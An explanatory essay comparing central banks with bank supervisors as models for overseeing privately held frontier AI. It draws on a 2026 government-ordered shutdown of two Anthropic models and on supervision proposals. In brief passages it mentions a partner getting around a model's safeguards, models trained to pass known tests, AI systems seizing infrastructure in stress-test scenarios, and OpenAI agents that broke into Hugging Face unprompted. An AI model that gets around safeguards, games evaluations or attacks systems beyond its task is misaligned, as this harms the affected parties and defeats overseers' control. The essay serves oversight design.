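# Central Bank or Bank Supervisor: What Kind of Authority Could Oversee Privately Held Frontier AI

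## What central banks, bank supervisors and AI overseers act on

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their day, and a handful of private companies train and own most of them. Proposals for overseeing those companies often borrow from finance, where the state has two different roles. A central bank issues a country's money and sets an interest rate that other rates follow. A bank supervisor monitors privately owned banks and makes them correct weaknesses that could cause them to fail. The US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England do both jobs, so a call for "a Fed for AI" could mean either.

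An ordinary interest rate decision shows how a central bank acts. On 16 September 2026 the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the group of Federal Reserve officials who decide US interest rates, voted 12–0 to raise its target range to 3.75–4.00 per cent (Federal Reserve, 2026). It kept the range there in October, according to the Federal Reserve's *FOMC Statement* (2026). The Fed can carry out such a decision largely by itself, because it pays interest on the balances that commercial banks keep with it, and its Board sets that interest by its own vote. In July 2026 the Fed announced a rate of 3.65 per cent that applied from the next day (Federal Reserve, 2026). In September it added a quarter of a point, and the central bank of the United Arab Emirates matched the change the same day, according to WAM's *CBUAE raises the Base Rate by 25 basis points* (2026). The rise did not need the agreement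 of commercial banks or of President Trump, who, according to Rugaber's *Federal Reserve keeps rates unchanged despite elevated inflation* (2026), had been demanding cuts.

Three months earlier, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its newest and most capable systems. Officials could not shut off the models themselves. They sent a private letter, and the company then disabled both models, as Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 in the evening, and the company had to cut off every customer, foreign or not, to be sure of complying.

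Anthropic had no practical way to check the nationality of millions of users at once, according to Happy Mag's *Anthropic's most powerful AI is back after an 18-day shutdown*, so an order about some users led to a worldwide shutdown. Officials may have foreseen this, but they did not order it. By contrast, when the Fed votes to raise rates by a quarter of a point, the interest it pays rises by that amount.

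### Instrument, custodian, supervisor

An instrument is what an authority sets or moves directly to get a result. The Fed's instrument is its policy rate, and the result it wants is 2 per cent inflation. Setting the rate does not guarantee that result. Rugaber points out that higher rates will not easily tame some of the forces behind current inflation, including energy prices and the rapid construction of AI infrastructure. The Fed can be wrong about whether its rate is high enough, but it does not need anyone else to comply when it sets the rate it pays.

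A custodian is a public body that itself holds and operates the instrument it is responsible for. A supervisor is a public body that watches over private firms, with rights to information and discretion to act on what it learns. Supervision is also more than regulation in the usual sense. Woods (2026), in *Clinical supervision*, a speech from the end of his time as the UK's chief bank supervisor, distinguishes the two by how closely officials follow the firm. A food or factory inspector checks from time to time whether a business keeps the rules, whereas a bank supervisor follows a large bank continuously, reads its business plans, studies its governance, and may ask for changes even if the bank has broken no rule. In some countries supervisors work on the bank's premises.

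Legislatures have given bank supervisors broad powers. Woods lists the powers to grant or revoke a bank's licence, demand information, require action, impose fines, and approve or remove managers and board members. Most of these powers work by getting the bank to do something. The main exception is revoking a licence, which the supervisor does itself. But that closes the bank, and supervisors usually aim to repair it.

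One institution can be both custodian and supervisor. The standard example is the Fed, which sets its policy rate and also supervises private banks. Two other federal bodies also supervise banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which Congress created during the Civil War, supervises national banks and grants their charters, the licences they need to operate as banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which dates from 1933, insures deposits, supervises many state-chartered banks and takes over insured banks that fail.

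One argument for having the Fed supervise banks is that much of its other work, including monetary policy, depends on a healthy banking system. Michael Barr, a member of the Fed's Board, made this argument in *The case for strong, effective banking supervision* (2025). Randal Quarles, formerly the Fed's vice chair for supervision, goes further in American Banker's *What comes next for the Fed's regulatory independence*. He says the Fed's founders wanted it mainly to supply cash to banks in times of stress, which is hard to do well without also supervising them, and that monetary policy is largely a job central banks invented for themselves later. If he is right, supervision was not a late addition to the Fed's work.

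Another complication in applying the central bank model to other industries is that most of the money people and businesses use is deposits at commercial banks, not central bank money. Woods cites the view, though he would not put it quite that way, that the state has in effect licensed private firms to create money. A central bank is therefore custodian of only the fairly narrow core of a large private system. Its instrument reaches households through banks' lending and deposits, and the state relies on supervision to keep those banks sound.

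The Bank of England spent decades as a central bank with hardly any supervisory role. In the 1920s its governor, Montagu Norman, thought that Barclays and Lloyds were taking dangerous risks by buying overseas businesses. Both banks were privately owned, and he had no power to make them sell. He could only refuse the overseas subsidiaries access to the Bank's own facilities, which had little immediate effect. Parliament gave the Bank a formal supervisory role in 1979, after a run of failures among smaller lenders.

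### Models, weights and compute

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on large amounts of data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that programmers write. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system, which often has hundreds of billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. This hardware, called compute, consists of the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train models and serve them to users.

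Private firms hold nearly all of this. The developers of the leading American models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hold the weights. Much of the compute belongs to cloud companies, which rent it out. Google is both a developer and a cloud company. Happy Mag reported that Anthropic also offers Fable 5 through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The money behind the data centres is largely private too. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September describe heavy private borrowing to finance AI infrastructure, which some market participants thought was pushing up yields on US government bonds.

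Governments are mostly customers for frontier AI. When Washington first eased its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June, it allowed Anthropic to release the model to a select group of American companies and government agencies, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The agencies could use the model, but Anthropic kept control of it.

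An overseer can't count on controlling a model's weights the way a central bank controls its interest rate, because weights are a file that can be copied. Nobody else can set the interest that the Fed pays, but a thief who copied a model's weights could run the model on other hardware, and an order to the original developer would then do little to restrict access to it. Some developers publish their weights, and no one can recall them afterward. Other companies' models also limit what an order to a single firm can achieve. Critics of the June shutdown complained that it gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up with American models, NDTV Profit reported.

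Models also change, often within weeks and sometimes under the same product name. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. When a user asks it about certain subjects, such as cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers instead, as Ghaffary and Eastland explained. After the shutdown, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with additional classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests. The product that Commerce cleared on 30 June was not quite the one it had restricted on 12 June, and a judgement about the earlier version would have been of little use in assessing the later one. An overseer has to decide whether it is judging the weights, the filters around them, or the service that customers see.

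Companies also run their models before releasing them to the public. Anthropic says that its staff, several private organisations, the US government and the UK government's model-testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. An earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, went to a group of companies in April and never had a broad public release, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The Commerce Department seems to have recognised that use inside the company matters, because its June directive also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. An authority whose powers began only at public release would miss anything that went wrong before then, including theft of the weights or dangerous use by insiders.

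### Dependence for action, for information and for expertise

An overseer that does not hold the models depends on the companies that do. It depends on them for action when they must carry out its decisions, for information when it learns what a model can do or what has gone wrong only from them or their business partners, and for expertise when it lacks the staff to interpret the facts it has.

Throughout the June episode, the government depended on Anthropic for action. Within weeks, in a softer case, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the first release of its model GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved. NDTV Profit quoted the company's warning that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". States have always relied on others to act, as tax offices and bank supervisors do, and a cease-and-desist order is still useful even though the bank must carry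 it out. This dependence matters less when the law behind an order is strong, but in June the law was uncertain. Ghaffary and Eastland reported legal questions over whether export controls can regulate access to AI models at all, and Anthropic obeyed without a court having answered them. It was already suing the Pentagon over a separate decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and News Anyway reported that a federal judge had put that label on hold. Since Anthropic was fighting one government decision in court while complying with another, an overseer cannot take its obedience for granted.

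The government got its information indirectly. Officials said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and CNN identified the partner as Amazon, which sells access to the model through its cloud service. Anthropic said the Commerce letter gave no details of the security concern. The company reviewed a demonstration of the technique and judged that it exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other publicly available models could find without the technique. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and an official without independent access to the model could not have tested it. Bank supervisors face a milder form of this problem because they have a legal right to inspect banks themselves. Woods describes how they still rely on banks' own governance and systems to find problems that they could not find alone.

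More access alone would not have settled the dispute. To decide whether the flaw was minor, someone in government had to reproduce the technique, run comparable tests on rival models and judge what a skilled attacker could do with the result. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his office had spent two weeks working closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Neither side published the technical changes that settled the matter, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the analysis came from the company seeking approval. Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. That may be sensible, since few people outside the developers know the systems as well, but it lets the company help write the tests it will later have to pass.

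Bank supervisors can lack staff as well as expertise. During Britain's banking crisis in the 1970s, the Bank of England allegedly had as few as six people working directly on supervision. Woods doubts that, even today, an entire supervisory body can be relied on to have both independence of mind and detailed knowledge of a complex industry. He also sees an unusually high risk of capture, in which officials come to share the outlook of the firms they supervise.

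An authority can escape one of these dependences and still have another. A government that seized a model's weights could shut the model down without asking anyone, but might still need the developer's engineers to explain what the model could do. Examiners with full access to a company's tests would have the information but no power to shut the model down. Much of the disagreement over how to oversee frontier AI is about which dependence to fear most, and four positions dominate it.

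Advocates of an AI central bank want an expert authority with some independence from elected politicians and its own instrument for governing frontier AI. Advocates of bank-style supervision would leave the models with the companies but give public examiners a legal right to look inside them and the power to order corrections. Advocates of public custody want the government to own or physically control the weights, the compute or both. Others would rely on industry-funded bodies that write and enforce rules for their members, on government-licensed private verifiers, and on lawsuits when models cause harm.

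## The case for an AI central bank, and how a central bank controls its instrument

The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a good argument for an AI central bank. The Commerce Department acted by private letter and on uncertain legal authority. The following month, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Silicon Valley was complaining about the ad hoc way Washington was slowing new releases. Anthropic and OpenAI thought the government's moves were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. A permanent authority with its own specialists could have tested the alleged flaw itself, explained its decision in public and held every developer to the same standard.

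It might also have resisted political pressure. A president who wants faster growth or a lead over China has a reason to let a dangerous model through, and one who dislikes a company has a reason to hold up a safe one. The damage from a bad release may come years later, under another president. Economists defend central bank independence on similar grounds, because a government can gain from low interest rates before an election and leave the inflation to its successor. The Fed raised rates in September 2026 although President Trump wanted cuts. In October, six days before the midterm elections, it voted 10–2 to leave them unchanged, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Fed holds rates as inflation stays high* reported.

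The Fed's seven governors have fourteen-year terms, according to *Instead of Firing Powell, Trump Could Add New Fed Governors*, so a governor who serves a full term works under at least two presidents and usually more. An AI authority with similar terms would have members who remembered how earlier models had behaved in testing and what the developers had promised.

The case also rests on speed and precision. The Fed can move its rate by a quarter of a point, see what happens and reverse the move a few weeks later. After the September decision, its new rates for loans to banks applied from the next day, although the rule that set them took effect only on 30 September, when the Federal Register published it (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new rates applied to every bank at once, whereas Commerce singled out one company.

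### Who has proposed one

The idea of a "Federal Reserve for AI" dates to at least June 2023, when the Marketplace radio programme *What if we had something like the Federal Reserve for AI?* (2023) raised it. The appeal was that central banks around the world tend to see a financial crisis in the same way and act on shared expertise. This is an argument for international coordination among experts, but it does not specify what an AI authority would control.

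The proposal that borrows most explicitly from the Federal Reserve is Aipolis' *A civic framework for the age of AI*, by Fred Lumiere. It calls for a self-funded Federal AI Safety Commission, which Lumiere describes as "one step beyond Federal Reserve independence". The Senate would confirm its seven members for staggered fourteen-year terms, and a president could remove them only for cause. The commission's main power would be to certify frontier models before release, but it would also monitor new risks and publish safety assessments. Lumiere's longer draft from April 2026, Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, makes the commission one of five proposals to Congress, alongside transparency reports and privacy rules.

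This copies the Fed's form closely, but that form depends partly on the Fed's instrument. The Fed can fund itself because it creates money, buys government bonds with it and earns interest on the bonds. It has passed nearly $850 billion in surplus to the Treasury since 2010, even after losses that began in late 2022. An AI commission would have no such income, so "self-funded" would probably mean charging fees to the developers it oversaw, as the OCC charges the banks it supervises.

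Other proposals resemble the Fed less. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for an independent commission of perhaps five members. He compares it to the agencies that regulate nuclear power, pollution and consumer finance, and mentions the Fed mainly because the Supreme Court has spared it while rejecting independence for most other agencies. He says the new body could be weak or very powerful. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and require its approval before a company could deploy an advanced system. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), reported that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison and judged that the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress.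 The department would have little of the Fed's independence from the president.

Many people who look to finance for a way to oversee AI choose securities regulation. In Business Today's *‘SEBI for AI’* (2025), Sanjeev Sanyal, an economic adviser to India's prime minister, proposed an AI counterpart to SEBI, the country's stock market regulator. A Lawfare article describes how Google, its AI chief Demis Hassabis and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent each took up the model of FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American brokers.

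A proposal with a similar name is for AI to run the central bank, which has nothing to do with who should oversee AI companies. In November 2026 the writer Sebastian Mallaby argued in the New York Times that software should set interest rates, and he called the system Milton. *The Bots Are Coming for the Federal Reserve* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported his argument with approval.

None of the proposals for overseeing AI would give the authority an instrument like the Fed's. Lumiere's commission could refuse a certificate and the Sanders–Casar department could refuse approval, but each would then depend on the developer to keep the model off the market.

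Copying only the form of a central bank also weakens one argument for independence. Katz and Miran (2024), in *Reform the Federal Reserve’s Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes*, want to shield interest rate decisions from short-term politics. But they object when the Fed buys mortgage bonds or lends to particular kinds of borrowers, because a rate change affects all credit markets while these programmes favour some people over others. They think officials who answer to voters should make such choices. A commission that certified models one at a time would approve one company's product and hold back another's, so their reasoning would call for more political control over it than a central bank has.

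Lumiere could reply that favouritism is easiest when officials decide about individual companies, so independence matters more for those decisions. But judges also need protection from interference in individual cases, and they don't run central banks. The case for independent decisions about models can therefore be made without the comparison to the Fed.

### How the Fed sets its rate

The Fed's instrument depends on its monopoly on reserves, the balances that commercial banks keep in accounts at the Fed and use to pay one another. Banks can get reserves from one another, but only the Fed can create them (Federal Reserve, *Interest on Reserve Balances (IORB) Frequently Asked Questions*, 2021). It does so by buying government bonds from investors and crediting banks' reserve accounts with the price.

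The FOMC targets the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans of reserves. This is a market price, so the Fed cannot set it directly. The FOMC announces a range, and the Fed sets several rates of its own that keep the market rate inside that range.

The most important of these is the interest the Fed pays on reserves, which it raised from 3.65 to 3.90 per cent in September. A bank that can earn 3.90 per cent at the Fed without risk has little reason to lend overnight at 3.80. The rate on reserves acts as a reservation rate, the lowest that a lender will accept, according to Federal Reserve Education's *Monetary Policy, Part 3*. Arbitrage also pulls up rates that fall below it, because banks that can borrow at 3.80 and earn 3.90 at the Fed compete to do so and bid the borrowing rate up.

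Money market funds and some other large lenders cannot earn interest on reserves, so the Fed offers them the overnight reverse repo. A fund gives the Fed cash until the next day in exchange for a government security and earns a rate the Fed sets. *The Federal Reserve's Two Key Rates* (2023), on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, describes how this rate and the rate on reserves together steer the market. The Fed also lends to banks at a rate it chooses. This limits how much banks will pay to borrow elsewhere, though many avoid borrowing from the Fed for fear of looking weak.

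The New York Fed's trading desk helps maintain these rates, following written instructions such as those in the Federal Reserve's *Implementation Note issued March 18, 2026* (2026). The desk buys bonds when reserves are at risk of running short. By September it had paused those purchases because reserves seemed ample. The Federal Reserve minutes describe the federal funds rate as steady relative to the interest on reserves.

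All of this works without anyone outside the Fed having to obey an order. Since March 2020 the Fed has not required banks to hold reserves. Banks hold them because they need them for payments and the Fed pays a competitive rate on them. A bank may ignore a change in that rate, but it loses money if it does.

The Fed has not always had this much control. Before 2008 it kept reserves scarce and paid no interest on them. Its trading desk had to estimate each day how many reserves banks would want, and the rate could jump when the desk guessed wrong. Congress then allowed the Fed to pay interest on reserves. The Fed warns that if it lost that power, banks would want far fewer reserves, the policy rate would plunge, and it could regain control only by selling vast quantities of bonds. The Fed has an interest in saying this, but even by its own account, an important part of its instrument depends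 on permission from Congress.

### From a quarter point to a loan

The first effects of the September rise were mechanical. A bank with $1 billion in its account at the Fed began to earn about $7,000 more a day. Overnight lenders could get a higher rate from the Fed, so they asked other borrowers for higher rates too.

Banks then had to pay more for short-term funds, and they tend to pass this on first through loans tied to short-term rates. A company with a $100 million loan of this kind would pay $250,000 more a year if its bank passed on the whole quarter point. Credit card rates usually follow quite soon. Fixed-rate mortgages depend instead on where investors think rates will be over many years. Nordqvist (2026), in *Fed raises rates to 3.75% to 4.00% as inflation remains elevated*, points out that the policy rate influences these costs but does not set them.

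Long-term rates had moved before the Fed did. Yields on US government bonds of two to ten years rose by about 0.35 percentage points in the weeks before the September meeting, more than the Fed then added to its own rate. Some of the rise came from investors who expected the Fed to act. According to the minutes, market commentators also blamed geopolitical tensions and uncertainty about the Treasury's bond buyback programme.

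The effect on spending is the slowest and least certain. Higher payments leave some households with less to spend, and some companies drop projects that no longer look profitable. In October the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, said that credit had tightened for some businesses and households, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026). He also thought higher rates could do a lot to cool investment in data centres, because the big technology companies increasingly borrow to build them. If he is right, the Fed already has some influence over how fast AI companies expand, but it cannot direct higher rates at a single dangerous model.

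The Fed has even less control over inflation. Fed staff estimated that prices in August were 3.8 per cent higher than a year earlier, against a goal of 2 per cent. The Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen’s Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed* argues that inflation and growth also depend on government budgets, regulation, supply and the decisions of millions of private actors. It adds that earlier in 2026 the Fed saw no chance of raising rates that year. This failure is hard to dispute, though the Cato Institute has long wanted to bind the Fed to rules and so has reason to stress such failures.

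### Who creates money

The Fed does not control the amount of money in the economy either. "Money creation in the modern economy" (Bank of England, 2014) explains that commercial banks create most of it when they lend. When a bank approves a $300,000 mortgage, it adds $300,000 to the borrower's account and records a loan of the same size as an asset. The deposit is new money, not money taken from another customer's savings. When the borrower pays the seller, the deposit moves to the seller's bank and reserves usually move with it, but the total quantity of reserves stays the same. As the borrower repays the loan, the money disappears.

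Many textbooks described the reverse, with the central bank fixing the quantity of reserves and banks lending out a multiple of it. The Bank of England's economists rejected that account. Banks lend when they find borrowers who seem likely to repay at a profitable rate, and they obtain any reserves they need afterwards. Capital rules, supervisors and the banks' own caution limit their lending. The policy rate also limits it, because it affects which loans are worth making and who wants to borrow.

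The Fed can therefore choose how many bonds it holds and what it pays on reserves, while banks and their customers largely decide how many dollars are in ordinary accounts. Even the quantity of reserves can change without a decision by the Fed. When people pay their taxes, for example, money leaves banks' reserve accounts and goes into the government's account at the Fed.

Between 1979 and 1982 the Fed tried to control the money supply more closely. Inflation was around 12 per cent when Paul Volcker, the new chair, announced on 6 October 1979 that the Fed would stop holding the federal funds rate close to a chosen level. Instead, it would set a path for bank reserves, and through them steer M1, a measure of money made up mostly of cash and checking accounts. At the time, banks had to hold reserves in proportion to their deposits. If M1 grew too fast, they would need more reserves than the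 Fed was supplying and would bid against one another for them, which would raise interest rates and slow lending.

In practice, the Fed could not keep such tight control. Banks' required reserves depended on their deposits two weeks earlier, so by the time banks needed the extra reserves, the extra money already existed. If the Fed refused to buy bonds, banks could borrow reserves from its lending window. The federal funds rate averaged about 11 per cent in September 1979, more than 17 per cent the following April, 9 per cent in July and nearly 19 per cent in December. M1 also fluctuated, partly because of credit controls that President Carter imposed in 1980. From 1981, banks nationwide could pay interest on checking accounts. People began to keep savings in them, which made M1 a poor guide to spending. The Fed set its M1 target aside in the autumn of 1982.

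Inflation fell below 4 per cent by the end of 1982, in a recession that pushed unemployment above 10 per cent. Milton Friedman, the leading advocate of controlling the money supply, complained that the Fed had adopted his language but not his policy. Many other economists think inflation fell because of very high interest rates, which the money targets gave Volcker political cover to allow. Hughes and Younger (2026) call the episode a "brief interlude", after which the FOMC formally began to target short-term interest rates.

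### Choosing the goal and choosing the means

In 1994 the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished two kinds of central bank independence. A bank with goal independence chooses its own goals. A bank with instrument independence decides how to use its tools, even if someone else has set the goal. They argued that central banks should have instrument independence but not goal independence.

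Congress gave the Fed its present goals in 1977: maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Richardson (2026) describes independent policymakers as people who pursue the public interest as Congress defines it, free of influence from the president, the banks and their own interests. The Fed has some room to interpret its goals, since Congress did not define stable prices and the Fed itself settled on 2 per cent inflation. In Britain the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England decides the interest rate.

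A central bank can also own an instrument without being free to use it. The United Arab Emirates pegs its currency to the dollar, so its central bank matched the Fed's September interest rate rise.

An AI commission would have trouble with both kinds of independence. Congress would need to give it a goal, and AI safety has no equivalent of 2 per cent inflation. Legislators would have to decide, for example, how much extra risk of a serious cyberattack the public should accept in return for better software and medical research. If they simply told the commission to approve models that were safe enough, the commission would be choosing its own goal, a freedom Debelle and Fischer thought central banks should not have. Its instrument independence would also be limited. It could decide for itself whether to grant a certificate, but it would rely on developers to respect a refusal.

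### An order to halt a model

The table traces a quarter-point rate rise and an order to halt a model from the decision to its wider effects. Bold marks the steps where a private company has to act before the authority gets the result it ordered.

| Stage | Fed raises its rate | Overseer orders a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The FOMC votes, using public statistics, surveys and its own staff's forecasts | Officials decide, often on evidence from the developer or its partners |
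| Carrying it out | The Fed pays more on accounts that it keeps itself | **The developer must switch off public access** |
| Other channels | Lenders raise their rates because it pays them to | **Cloud companies that offer the model must switch it off too** |
| Use inside the company | No equivalent | **The developer must stop its own staff from running the model** |
| Checking | The Fed watches overnight market rates | **The developer and its cloud partners must provide records or let inspectors in** |
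| Keeping it in force | The rate stands until the Fed changes it | **The developer must keep the weights secure and unused** |
| Wider effects | Banks, companies and households respond as they choose | Users may move to rival models |

The Fed depends heavily on private decisions, but only for the wider effects of its rate. The overseer needs a company to act at five earlier points. Limits on use inside the company are probably the hardest to enforce, because customers notice when a public service goes offline, while outsiders may never learn that staff are still running the model.

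A halt order can still be useful. An American company with investors, government contracts and executives who can go to prison has strong reasons to obey a clear order, and Anthropic obeyed an unclear one. If a developer complies, a halt can be more direct than anything in monetary policy. The Fed cannot cancel a single risky loan by raising rates, but Anthropic withdrew two specific models from every customer worldwide. The difference from the Fed matters most when a company fights the order in court, misunderstands it or quietly evades it, or when a thief already has a copy of the weights.

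Both authorities also lose influence when people have alternatives. A central bank in a country where people save and borrow in dollars can still set its own rate, but the rate affects less of the economy. An AI overseer has the same problem when users can switch to a foreign or openly published model, and it has no equivalent of the central bank's monopoly on reserves. Government control of compute might come closer to such a monopoly, which is part of the case for public custody.

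The Fed can change its own rate without anyone's help, while an AI overseer has to ask or order a company to act. This difference largely disappears in the final results, because the Fed's control over money, credit and inflation is much looser than the phrase "central bank" suggests. Fourteen-year terms and independent funding could give the overseer better judgement and more courage, but a developer would still have to turn off the model.

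## The case for supervising AI companies the way banks are supervised

Advocates of bank-style supervision accept that officials would depend on AI companies to act, as bank supervisors depend on banks. They want officials to know enough and have enough legal power that a company gains little by delaying.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills defines supervision by two powers that bank supervisors have: access to information and discretion to act on it. Without opening an investigation, officials can read internal documents, interview staff at every level, look at new products before launch and require changes when something worries them. Without discretion, they could not act on a problem they saw growing, and without access to information they would have to act on tips, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026.

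The regime would depend on a law that bans developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of compute, unless they submit to supervision. The ban would work roughly like the charter requirement in banking, where a firm that refuses examination cannot be a bank. A compute threshold is fairly easy to check, but it becomes less useful over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute.

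Supervised companies would report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results, and officials could ask for more information or sit in on internal meetings. Wills expects supervisors to begin by spreading good safety practice among developers. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. They could also see capabilities that a company had not announced and monitor how its staff used its own models.

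Wills wants supervisors to start with informal guidance and escalate only if they need to. In the dispute over Fable 5, supervisors might have asked for extra classifiers while the model stayed online, whereas Commerce went straight to a licence requirement.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind his summary, he would allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation can reach the goal, where the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could work. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. Supporters of private verifiers or lawsuits would dispute the first, and nobody can be sure of the third before a government tries it.

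Wills would also supervise companies rather than individual models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, published a related argument that rules aimed at models or their uses may miss the most worrying risks of frontier development. American law has regulated corporate entities for centuries, notably in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. Fable 5's safeguards changed within 18 days under the same company.

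### Teams that stay with one company

The largest American banks get the most intensive supervision. They send the Fed daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. Examiners meet their managers regularly, make unscheduled inquiries and examine some subjects in much more depth. Officials stay with the same bank long enough to learn its systems and personalities. In 2014 the Fed had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important banking groups.

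Some advocates want teams like these for AI developers. The examiners would start with the company's own controls, asking who decides that a model is safe to release, on what evidence, and who can object. If a safety test gave a surprising result, they could run it again. They would need logs of what models produce, the reasoning that models write out before answering, and versions that don't refuse requests, which developers use to test what a model could do if its safeguards failed. They would rarely need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. They could be based at the company, as OCC examiners are at large banks, or work mostly from their own offices, as British supervisors do.

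This kind of supervision is expensive, so its supporters reserve it for industries that meet four conditions. The firms must be too complex to understand from standard reports, and they must be able to become unsafe between scheduled inspections. An accident must be harmful enough to justify the expense, and there must be few enough firms to give each one a team. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants, which have resident federal inspectors, and perhaps three to six companies at the AI frontier. Supporters add that an examiner who can ask for anything is harder to game than a form with fixed questions.

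Frontier AI clearly meets the conditions on complexity and speed. The evidence on cost is weaker. Woods cites research that puts the average cost of a financial crisis at around 43 per cent of GDP, and AI has no comparable record. Wills concedes that many of the most serious AI risks are still speculative, but he sees this as a reason for supervision, because officials can watch for such risks without imposing heavy rules now. The number of companies may grow as it gets cheaper to train a model to a given level of capability, and a supervisor would then need to supervise the smaller ones more lightly.

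Two professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School made a similar case in May 2026. Their article appears to be Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), published in the Wall Street Journal on 18 May. *Experts Everywhere*, a hostile post on the blog A Plebe's Site, quotes their view that bank supervision is "the best framework for overseeing the most advanced AI labs". They prefer it to product-safety laws and to an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before sale. They argue that banks are too complex for legislation alone and change too fast for a single approval to mean much. Industry fees would fund their proposed AI supervisor. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would be protected from daily political pressure.

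Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, added detail in a Financial Times column that September. He wants Congress to create an AI supervision office and to start with the safety of models, because he thinks lawmakers tried to tackle too many of social media's problems at once and so failed to regulate it. The office would place technically trained examiners at each frontier developer from the first stages of a model's design. They would also run stress tests, much as the Fed each year makes the largest banks show that they could survive a severe recession. An AI company would face a scenario it had not seen and have to show that its staff could override or shut down a system that had taken control of a power grid, payment network or transport system.

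The Fed has published its stress-test recession scenario before banks report their results, contrary to Hughes's claim that it keeps its scenarios secret so that banks can't rehearse. The Fed did long keep its own models for estimating losses secret. Secrecy may matter more for AI, because a developer that knows the test can train a model to pass it.

### Embedded evaluators

Hughes was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei's two reasons were that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Nobody had told the agents to attack it.

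Amodei's first step was to give outside evaluators a permanent place inside each frontier developer. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes their job as checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess finished models and the processes that train them. Amodei promised them badges, computers and almost complete access, and cited bank supervision as a precedent, according to Hughes. His next steps, agreements among developers in democratic countries and then among governments, would need someone to verify that companies kept their commitments.

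Anthropic already publishes reports of several hundred pages on its models. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator with an employee's access could find what the company had left out, but the company could still decide what the public learned unless the evaluator had a right to publish or report to officials.

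Anthropic and OpenAI committed themselves to the idea. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would "do the same" and share more soon, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", which Outlook India, in *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, interpreted as support for the argument but not for any specific policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In November Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and described the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them.

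A voluntary evaluator may see as much as a bank examiner, but needs the company's consent. A bank cannot cancel its examiner's access after an unwelcome finding, and the examiner can order changes. Amodei wants governments to make the arrangement official, which would close part of this gap, but much would still depend on who chose and paid the evaluators. Hughes objects on this ground to the Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill that OpenAI has partly endorsed. As he described it in September, the bill would make the largest AI companies hire federally approved evaluators for continuing safety reviews. He compares this to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the firms whose products they rated, and wants public examiners to do the work instead. A company that picked its own embedded evaluators would create the same conflict of interest.

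### Whether AI developers hold a public power

The legal scholar Lev Menand explains in *Why Supervise Banks?* (2021) why governments station officials inside banks but not inside every complicated and dangerous industry. An economy needs a supply of money that can grow and shrink with business. A government that created all of it would also have to decide who could borrow, so Congress charters private banks to create most of it through lending. On this view, a bank's managers are contractors who exercise a public power, and the government that hired them supervises them as a condition of holding it.

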